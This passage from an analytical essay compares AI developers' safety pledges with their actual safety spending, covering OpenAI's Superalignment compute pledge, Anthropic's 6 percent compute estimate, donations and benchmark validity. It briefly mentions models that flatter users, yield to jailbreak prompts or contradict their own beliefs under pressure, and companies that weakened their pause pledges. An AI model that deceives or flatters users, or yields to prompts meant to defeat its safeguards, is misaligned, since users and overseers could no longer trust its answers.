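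The gifts don't clearly count as a cost of Anthropic's safety campaign either, because Public First Action campaigns for policies and not for Anthropic's reputation. But promoting the policies and promoting the company are hard to separate completely. When it announced the July gift, Anthropic (2026) called its own policy framework the strongest proposal from any leading AI developer or policymaker, and said it hoped to raise "the salience of this urgent policy debate".

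Anthropic's $40 million is best listed separately from research funding because it paid for no research. It is more than five times OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project, so counting both as research funding would make Anthropic look far more generous to outside researchers than OpenAI.

Accounts also differ on how the money can be used. Anthropic says neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. But Houghtaling (2026), in *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About*, reports that super PACs backed by Anthropic were spending heavily on a congressional race in Ohio. (Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.) Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic among the developers and individuals who gave over $180 million to super PACs and other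 political groups to elect candidates they favoured.

Both accounts could be right if the super PACs were spending other donors' money. Even then, a gift that pays for an organisation's public education can free its other funds for elections. The restriction's wording shows only what Anthropic's money may pay for, not what the recipients and their allies would have done without it.

Personal donations should also be listed separately. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reports a personal gift by Dario Amodei. The company didn't pay it, so it counts as neither company safety spending nor a company campaign cost.

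### Credits for Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, comes closest to a tie-in with a donation cap. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix them before attackers did. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $2.5 million in cash to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

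The credit rises as participants use the model, up to $100 million, much as Yoplait's donation rose with each lid sent in. But the participants receive the credit themselves, so no customer buys something believing that a charity will benefit. Anthropic also stated the limit openly.

People may mistake the maximum for the amount given. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* left out the words "up to" and described Anthropic as giving participants $100 million in credits. Only the $4 million in cash was a fixed amount. If participants used $30 million of credits, the total contribution would be at most $34 million, about a third of the $104 million a hasty reader would count.

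Even $34 million would overstate the cost, because it values the credits at list price, which includes whatever Anthropic earns above the cost of running the model. Anthropic set the participants' price at $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 for each million that it writes, so $100 million would pay for 800 billion tokens of output. A yogurt company would overstate its costs in the same way if it valued donated yogurt at the supermarket price.

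Anthropic's accounts allow a rough correction. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, puts revenue at 2.08 times the cost of compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and at 1.72 times in the third. To convert credits into an approximate cost, divide their list value by this ratio:

| Credits used, at list price | Cost at the second-quarter ratio | Cost at the third-quarter ratio |
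|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $14 million | $17 million |
| $100 million | $48 million | $58 million |

These figures are probably still too high, since Anthropic's compute costs include work other than answering customers' requests, such as training new models. Sacra warns that the ratio isn't a profit margin. On the other hand, Mythos Preview may cost more to run, relative to its price, than Anthropic's average model.

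List price is best used as an upper limit on the cost of the free credits. One good argument for using it as the actual cost is that, if Anthropic had no computing capacity to spare, each free request would displace one that a customer would have paid for, and the company would lose the full price. Capacity does seem to have been tight. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic said it had paid significantly more for compute on short notice than under its long-term contracts. But the argument assumes that participants' requests displaced those of paying customers. Some participants may also become paying customers once their credits run out, in which case the credits work partly as a free trial.

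The recipients include Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and JPMorgan Chase, which could easily have paid for the model themselves. But they were also supposed to check open-source software that many other people rely on, so the benefit may spread well beyond them. Fixing software before attackers can exploit it with AI reduces one of the risks of AI systems, so it could count as safety spending under a broad definition, but not under one limited to research on the models themselves.

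To settle the amount, Anthropic would have to publish how many credits participants used and what it cost to serve them.

### Matching employees' gifts

Anthropic's promise to its own staff is by far the largest of the five. Employees can pledge some of their shares to charity, and the company adds shares of its own. According to Canelakes, who cites plan documents from the company's stock market filing, Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. About half the staff take part.

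If an employee on the better terms pledges 1,000 shares, the company therefore adds 3,000. At the closing price of $87.64 on November 23, 2026, her pledge would be worth about $88,000 and the match about $263,000.

Anthropic's matching plan shares one feature with a charity tie-in: a person's act triggers a stated gift. But that person is an employee who can read the plan's terms, and a customer's subscription doesn't affect the match. If Anthropic hid a limit on the matching, it would mislead its staff, not its customers.

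The program has a real cost to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) puts non-cash charitable contributions at $1.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 12 percent of that quarter's revenue. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, but would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without the charge. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company's adjusted profit figures leave these charges out, so an investor who reads only those figures won't see the cost.

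The eventual total could be much larger. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring about $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. That is 2.3 matching shares for each share pledged, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. The dollar values depend on the share price.

But employees choose the charities, and Anthropic's matching terms don't require them to choose AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes nonprofits hoping for money for causes from global health to animal welfare. If 1 percent of the third-quarter charge went to AI safety research, that would be about $20 million, nearly twice what the AI Safety Fund's donors announced in 2023. Employees could also give everything to malaria nets, which might do a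 great deal of good but wouldn't be safety spending.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the stock market launch. In its filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. As with Amodei's political donation, the money would come from individuals, not the company. The co-founders haven't decided who will receive it.

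The timing also makes the matched gifts hard to count. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They may also put the shares in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and have no annual payout requirement. Anthropic could therefore record a cost in 2026 for shares that don't reach a working charity for years. Anyone counting any of the matching as safety spending would need to know which organisations received the shares and when.

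## Checking a pledge stated as a share of resources

A resource pledge gives a percentage, which makes it harder to check than a fixed sum like OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project. A reader needs to know:

- What is the percentage a share of? "Compute" can mean a number of chips, the hours those chips run, or the money the developer spends on them.
- On what date does the developer measure the total?
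- Over what period will it provide the share, and on what schedule?
- Who can confirm that it did?

The date on which a developer's compute is counted can act as a cap on its pledge. A promise of 20 percent of the compute it has today sets a fixed amount for safety, although the percentage makes it sound as if the amount will grow with the company. Chips bought later add nothing, just as Yoplait's lids added nothing to its donation after the first 200,000. If the developer instead promised 20 percent of whatever compute it has at any given time, the amount would rise with each purchase.

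### The wording of OpenAI's pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. The company aimed to solve the problem in four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

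Unlike Yoplait in 1999, OpenAI published its limit. The words "to date" set the base at July 2023, but they were easy to miss. The South China Morning Post left them out when it reported that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike also left them out in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), where he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He was right in 2023, when a fifth of the company's compute was a lot for a new research team.

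Other parts of the wording were less clear. Readers disagreed at the time about whether "secured" covered only the chips OpenAI was already using or also chips on order. It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI assigned it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so research outside the Superalignment team could count. But the company described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer, so counting that existing work toward the 20 percent would be hard to justify.

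### What 20 percent comes to when compute grows

This example uses a made-up growth rate, not an estimate of OpenAI's. Suppose a developer starts with chips that do one unit of computing work a year, and its total compute triples each year. The developer sets aside a block equal to 20 percent of its starting chips and runs it for all four years.

| Year | Total compute | Safety block | Share of that year's total |
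|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| All four | 40 | 0.8 | 2% |

The developer keeps its promise to the letter, and safety gets 2 percent of the compute. With *s* for the promised share, *g* for the yearly growth factor and *T* for the number of years, the share of the total is

*s* × *T* ÷ (1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*^(*T*−1))

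If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, the same block would be 5.3 percent of the total. It would be 20 percent only if compute did not grow at all.

Even the Superalignment team didn't know how OpenAI would calculate its share. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source familiar with the team's work who said nobody had told it whether to expect "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". A third possibility was 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth. The confusion probably comes from the word "compute", which can mean chips or the work they do. A fifth of a company's chips can run for all four years, but the company can use up a fifth of a quantity of computing work at any pace.

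In the tripling example, the readings come out very differently:

| Reading | Safety compute over four years | Share of the 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 8 units | 20% |
| 20% of the starting stock, and of chips on order that arrive in year 2 | 2 units | 5% |
| 20% of the starting stock, every year | 0.8 units | 2% |
| 5% of the starting stock, every year | 0.2 units | 0.5% |

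The most generous reading gives safety 40 times as much as the least generous.

If a pledge has no schedule, the longer the company waits, the smaller the share of its compute it needs to keep the pledge. In the example, a developer that gave its safety researchers no compute for three years could still keep the pledge by providing all 0.8 units in the fourth year, using 3 percent of that year's compute. That delay would undermine the pledge's purpose, which was to solve the problem before much more powerful systems arrived.

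### What the Superalignment team got

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received far less through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

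Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members within the company, less than a year into the four-year pledge.

The sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting compute started. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

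The sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They were also close to a team that had reason to want more chips. But their accounts match what Leike wrote under his own name, and together they are good evidence that the team got much less than a fifth of the compute. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal pledge, because they describe the compute one team received, and other teams may have used some on the same problem. OpenAI could also have been planning to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, although disbanding the main team in the first year makes that hard to believe.

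OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". Their reply, as Kahn reports it, contained no figure for compute. They wanted to put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. That may be a sensible approach to safety research, but it is close to the work that OpenAI had listed separately in 2023, so counting it toward the 20 percent would change the terms of the pledge.

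More safety researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight in August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Their departures may reflect morale, but they don't show how much compute OpenAI used on alignment.

The pledge's four years end in July 2027. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used on superintelligence alignment.

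### What the OpenAI nonprofit has given

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and that nonprofit still controls the company. US nonprofits file public tax returns, so its finances are public, unlike the company's compute. According to WDBO's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press story from March 2026, the nonprofit reported expenses of $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and granted $7.6 million.

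The drop in 2019 doesn't show that OpenAI did less safety work. The 2018 figure covered a working research lab, and much of the lab's work and its costs presumably moved to the for-profit business. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that the tax forms were poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities served its charitable mission.

In October 2025 OpenAI finalised a deal with regulators that left the nonprofit's board in charge and clarified the nonprofit's stake in the company. OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, committed $25 billion that month, with no time frame, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with the risks of AI. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least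 $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The $1 billion includes early payments toward the $25 billion, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

At the end of 2025 the foundation held $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It granted about $41 million that year, or roughly 2.5 cents for every $100 it held.

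As with compute, the conclusion depends on the base. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a New York Times report on the tax filing, says the foundation entered 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. Its grants that year were therefore almost three times its opening funds. Opening funds are the fairer base for 2025, because nearly all of the foundation's wealth was a stake in OpenAI, and the October deal had only just settled the size of that stake. The foundation's holdings will be a better base in later years, once it has had time to turn some of them into cash.

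Hardly any of the 2025 money went to AI safety. The foundation gave $40.5 million of it to 208 community organisations for work such as teaching people about AI and strengthening civic life.

Grants grew much faster in 2026. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from December 4, reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the past eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The item cites the tax filing for these figures, but the filing stops at the end of 2025, so they must have another source, perhaps the foundation itself.

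| Stage | Amount | Part for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged, October 2025 | $25 billion, no time frame | Not stated |
| Pledged, March 2026 | At least $1 billion over a year, partly counted in the $25 billion | Not stated |
| Granted in 2025 | About $41 million | Close to none |
| Approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | Not stated |
| Paid in those eight months | Hundreds of millions | Not stated |

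The foundation appears on course to approve Taylor's promised $1 billion well ahead of schedule. It has paid out less than it has approved, which is normal for grants that run over several years.

The safety part is much harder to find. The best clue is from mid-2026, when Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the AI resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and "AI model safety". Only model safety, which includes alignment research and independent testing, resembles what the Superalignment team was meant to do. If the foundation split $130 million evenly, which is only an assumption, model safety would get about $33 million, more than four times OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project. Someone with a broader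 definition of safety might also count the pandemic and cybersecurity grants, since AI could make both kinds of attack easier.

Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, and that the foundation now sees this as "only one part of the puzzle". He may well be right, but a dollar for AI resilience could go to air filters or to research on teenagers, so it can't be counted as a dollar for alignment research.

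Several of the foundation's large grants in 2026 went to other causes. It announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Another $50 million went to 163 local nonprofits in a second round of the community fund (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The foundation had earlier topped up the first round to $50 million (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). It also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services.

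These 2026 grants and the resilience grants total about $405 million, excluding the Rockefeller partnership, whose cost the two foundations share. That leaves nearly $600 million of the reported $1 billion for the jobs programme, further resilience grants and anything else. Nobody outside the foundation can say what fraction went to safety until it publishes a full list.

### Promises to pause that companies later weakened

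A company can also change a pledge after getting credit for it. Some AI developers had pledged to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger levels. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

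The institute reports that the reason is competition. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The argument for this is serious. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous systems from less careful people. But the companies already had competitors when they originally pledged to stop, and they took credit for those pledges.

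Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute points out that these calls would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None of the companies has promised to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause, so none has to act until its rivals agree.

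The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute's position matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of a company's policy. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, computer scientist and reviewer Stuart Russell accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is his interpretation of their plans, and a weaker pause pledge doesn't prove it.

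A weaker pause pledge also doesn't mean that a company spends less on safety. A developer could drop its promise to pause while hiring twice as many safety researchers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade in the index, a C+, even though it was one of the four companies that had weakened their pledges, and none of the index's 37 indicators measures the size of a safety budget.

But a resource pledge is usually just as voluntary, and the company can rewrite it just as easily. Anyone who plans to check one should save a dated copy of the original announcement and measure the company against that version, including any words like "to date" that the headlines left out.

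## Estimating what a developer spends on safety

A dated copy of a pledge shows what a developer promised, but its safety spending is harder to find out because no AI developer appears to publish a full safety budget. Outsiders have to estimate spending from figures for money, staff or compute.

Money is the best unit for comparing safety work with a campaign, since the campaign's cost is also in dollars. But company accounts usually put safety researchers' salaries in the same research and development line as everyone else's. A headcount shows how many people work on safety, but it leaves out the chips they use, and it is unclear how to count an engineer who spends half her week on a product. Compute is easier to check than either. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the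 speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But a compute figure leaves out salaries and understates safety work that mostly takes people's time, such as reading a model's answers or writing rules for when to stop training.

Different measures of a developer's safety spending can differ widely and all be accurate. Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety, and each uses about a quarter as much compute as each of the other researchers. Safety then accounts for 20 percent of the research staff but about 6 percent of the research compute.

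### Anthropic's 6 percent

The one recent measurement from inside a developer is Anthropic's estimate that safety research took about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. The post also covers how much AI research AI itself does and how well people oversee AI agents.

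Anthropic called this a conservative estimate. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company did not count work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse. A broader definition of safety would therefore give a higher figure.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented breakdown of a developer's compute. Research that makes models more capable takes 64 percent of the total, other research takes 4 percent, and safeguard classifiers take another 4 percent. The other research is 5.9 percent of all research compute, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. Counting the classifiers as safety research too raises the share to 11 percent, with no change in what the developer does.

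Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6 percent doesn't directly measure its whole safety effort. This is plausible, but a share can also be low because managers turn down requests, as they routinely did when OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for more chips. A developer could make its figure much more informative by publishing how much compute its safety researchers requested as well as how much they got.

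The period is also very short. If safety used 6 of 100 units in a week when a large training run used 40, the same safety work would be 10 percent of the total once that run ended. IT之家 reports that Anthropic hopes to keep publishing these measurements, and later ones would show whether July was typical.

Two news reports describe a second number from the same post differently, so it is best not to rely on it for now. IT之家 reports that safety's share was about 12 percent when Anthropic counted only the research that AI systems carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven research made up about 12 percent of research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work.

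### What 6 percent might be in dollars

The 6 percent is a share of Anthropic's research compute, not of its total compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that one developer spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers, based on the developer's 2026 accounts. If Anthropic used 27 percent of its compute for customers and 73 percent for research, safety research would use about 4.4 percent of the total.

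Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion to dollars. Its charitable charge of $1.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly 12 percent of revenue, so revenue was about $16.5 billion. Sacra put revenue at 1.72 times the cost of compute and infrastructure, which makes that cost about $9.6 billion.

| Research's share of compute | Research compute, per quarter | Safety research at 6% |
|---|---|---|
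| 50% | $4.8 billion | $290 million |
| 73% | $7.0 billion | $420 million |

This comes to between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion a year, before salaries. The weakest step is treating one week in July as typical of the whole quarter. The calculation also assumes that an hour of computing costs the same whether a researcher or a customer uses it. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even the lower quarterly figure is nearly 40 times OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project.

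No other developer appears to have published a comparable share. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but it has not said how much of that the researchers received. As late as November 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed regular, audited reports of this kind as a first step.

Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute, but even that estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is unclear how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business. It is also debatable whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals should include the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run those developers' models for their own cloud customers. Including those chips would lower safety's share of total compute even if the safety work stayed the same.

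### Staff numbers

Current safety headcounts are harder to find than compute figures, and no large developer appears to publish one. The figure of about 25 for OpenAI's Superalignment team is from 2024 and covers only that team. A headcount might also include security engineers, policy staff and people who review misuse by customers, and these groups could outnumber the researchers.

Comparing budgets also requires a cost per person, not just a headcount. If a developer had 500 safety staff who each cost $1 million a year (both numbers are invented), it would spend $500 million on them. That is less than half of the rough annual estimate for Anthropic's safety compute, so counting only salaries could miss most of the spending.

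Some wikis say that AI companies spend 5 to 10 percent of their budgets on safety, without giving a source. Anthropic's 6 percent falls inside this range but doesn't support it, because that figure is a share of research compute, not of the company's budget. The wikis also don't give a year, a list of companies or a definition of safety, so nobody could check the $1 billion to $2 billion that the range would imply for a company that spends $20 billion a year.

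### Counting publications

Some people count publications instead, since anyone can read those. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind (from 2023 onward). Finke used a Google AI model to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

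OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's clearly fell. Finke called the fall the biggest surprise in the data and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023. But Finke also noted that the share of safety research inside Anthropic may not have changed, and that the people who build its products may simply have started to publish more, which would fit the same data.

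Finke acknowledged that the count gives a post on a company's front page the same weight as a paper in a long index, and that the margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do. The OpenAI sample also averages only about six posts a year, so a single post can move a year's share by 17 percentage points.

Readers of a repost on an online forum found more problems with the count. One pointed out that it missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment site, so it understates Anthropic's safety share. Finke agreed that the count needed a second version. Another reader argued that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. This omission inflates the safety share of all three companies, and nobody can correct for it from public data. DeepMind does publish a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, which makes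 its safety share look smaller next to the others.

Anthropic's own website shows how much the definition matters. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 232 posts under seven teams, and the safety share depends on which teams count:

| Teams counted as safety | Posts | Share of the 232 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 | 22% |
| Alignment and Interpretability | 85 | 37% |
| The above and the Frontier Red Team | 124 | 53% |
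| The above and Societal Impacts | 154 | 66% |

Interpretability studies how models work internally, and the Frontier Red Team tests what they can do, including dangerous things. Each of these definitions is defensible. But even the strictest gives a share more than three times the 6 percent that Anthropic measured by compute, partly because none of the seven teams trains new versions of Claude. Someone who cited the 66 percent as a measure of Anthropic's priorities would be badly wrong.

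### Work that is both safer and easier to sell

Even with full access to a developer's records, an auditor would have to decide how to count work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell. For example, a model that follows instructions well is less likely to do something its user didn't want, and customers will pay more for it. People can agree that such work improves safety and still disagree about whether the developer should get credit for it.

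Anthropic left all such work out of its 6 percent. Dean and Larsen would do the same, since they count research as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* why a strict rule appeals to people who want to slow AI development. If a law limited capability research, companies would try to relabel it, so these people would rather restrict some harmless work by mistake than let real capability research through. Westover and Sheffield reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a developer does as capability work, partly because they want companies to be free to use the rest of their compute on safety.

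The strict rule makes sense for a speed limit, but it would be unfair to accuse a developer of safety-washing on that basis alone. The rule would give no credit for research that prevents serious harm if the research also improved the product. The loosest rule is no better, because a developer could count almost any improvement in its model's reliability.

It is better to record the shared work separately and give a range. If 6 percent of a developer's research compute goes to work that helps only safety, and another 14 percent to work that helps both safety and capabilities, the safety share of its research compute is between 6 and 20 percent. Anthropic has not published a figure for its shared work, so the top of its range is unknown.

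As a partial solution, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring developers to publish what their safety compute produces. A developer would then have less reason to pass off valuable product research as safety work, because its competitors could read the results. But some safety findings, such as a new way to get around a model's safeguards, may be dangerous to publish.

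### Testing whether a safety score measures safety

Developers often support safety claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. In *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper that shares its name with the LessWrong post, Ren, Basart and colleagues proposed checking each safety benchmark by asking whether generally more capable models also score higher on it. If they do, a developer could raise its safety score just by training a bigger model.

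They first took 26 chat models and combined each one's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much as possible of the variation between models, and it accounted for about 71 percent of it. Then they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks, the measure is

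correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

If five models came in the same order on both lists, the correlation would be 100 percent. If the bottom two swapped places on one list, it would be 90 percent. A correlation near zero means capability is a poor predictor of the safety score, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
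|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

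For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the top three benchmarks in the table are at least as close to general capability as a typical capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with general capability. The researchers criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one of them, a version of a bias test with a correlation of 76.8 percent, as a safety result.

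The test has limits, some of which Ren and colleagues point out. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one. A high correlation suggests that the property will improve anyway as models get more capable, so a developer deserves little credit for the improvement, even if the property is important.

A benchmark that fails this test can still be useful on a single model. The Brier score, for example, measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5 percent, because the score rewards correct answers as well as confidence that reflects the chance of error. But if a new method improves one model's Brier score, it may well have made that model's confidence more reliable.

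Readers can use the paper to test a developer's evidence that a project was about safety, but not to estimate what the project cost. If the evidence is that a new model scored higher than the last one on TruthfulQA, the gain may come from the new model's size. The developer should be able to show that the same model scores better with the safety work than without it.

In 2025, several of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The original correlations also need updating, because they come from models such as Llama-3 70B, which are far behind current ones, and the paper recommends repeating the test as training methods change.

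### A third of the research budget

People who think 6 percent is too low need some idea of what would be enough. The best-known proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024), which called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work behind modern AI. They and their colleagues argued that companies were putting far more into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and that solving the remaining safety problems would take serious research.

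Anthropic's 6 percent covers only compute and uses a narrower definition of safety, so it can't be compared directly with the one-third target. But suppose a developer spends $70 of every $100 of its research budget on compute and $30 on staff. If 6 percent of the compute spending goes to safety, that is $4.20. To reach a third of the whole budget, the developer would also have to spend $29.13 of the $30 for staff on safety, leaving almost nobody for other work. To meet the target without doing that, it would have to give safety much more compute or count work that Anthropic left out.

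Critics of a fixed share have good arguments. Safety researchers may not be able to use a third of a huge budget well, especially if the compute budget grows much faster than the number of people who know how to use it. A target also gives developers a reason to relabel product work as safety. And a percentage doesn't account for a developer's size, since 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute may support more safety research than a third of a small developer's whole budget.

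Gan studies where the compute should come from, which the proposal leaves open. In Gan's economic model, a developer divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Taking compute from customers reduces their service right away. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and also delays when that research finishes and frees its chips to serve customers. Which loss is smaller depends on how much compute capability research was using. When the share of compute not serving paying customers is as large as the 73 percent in one lab's accounts, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss.

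The model gives some support to a fixed share. Among the rules Gan tested, committing to a constant share in advance did almost as well as waiting to learn how well safety research works, as long as safety research didn't also speed up capabilities. Much real safety work may speed them up. Gan's starting point of 5 percent of compute for safety is an assumption, so it doesn't count as a second measurement alongside Anthropic's.

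One reader of Finke's count rejected the exercise, arguing that none of these companies does safety work that could prevent human extinction. If that is right, a developer could meet the one-third target and be no safer. We can't tell from a budget whether the objection is right, but it is a good reason not to treat a high percentage as proof that a developer's models are safe.

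## Comparing the cost of a safety campaign with safety spending

To find out whether a safety campaign outweighs safety spending, divide the cost of the campaign by the same developer's safety spending over the same period. With *C* for the cost of the campaign and *S* for the safety spending:

ratio = *C* ÷ *S*

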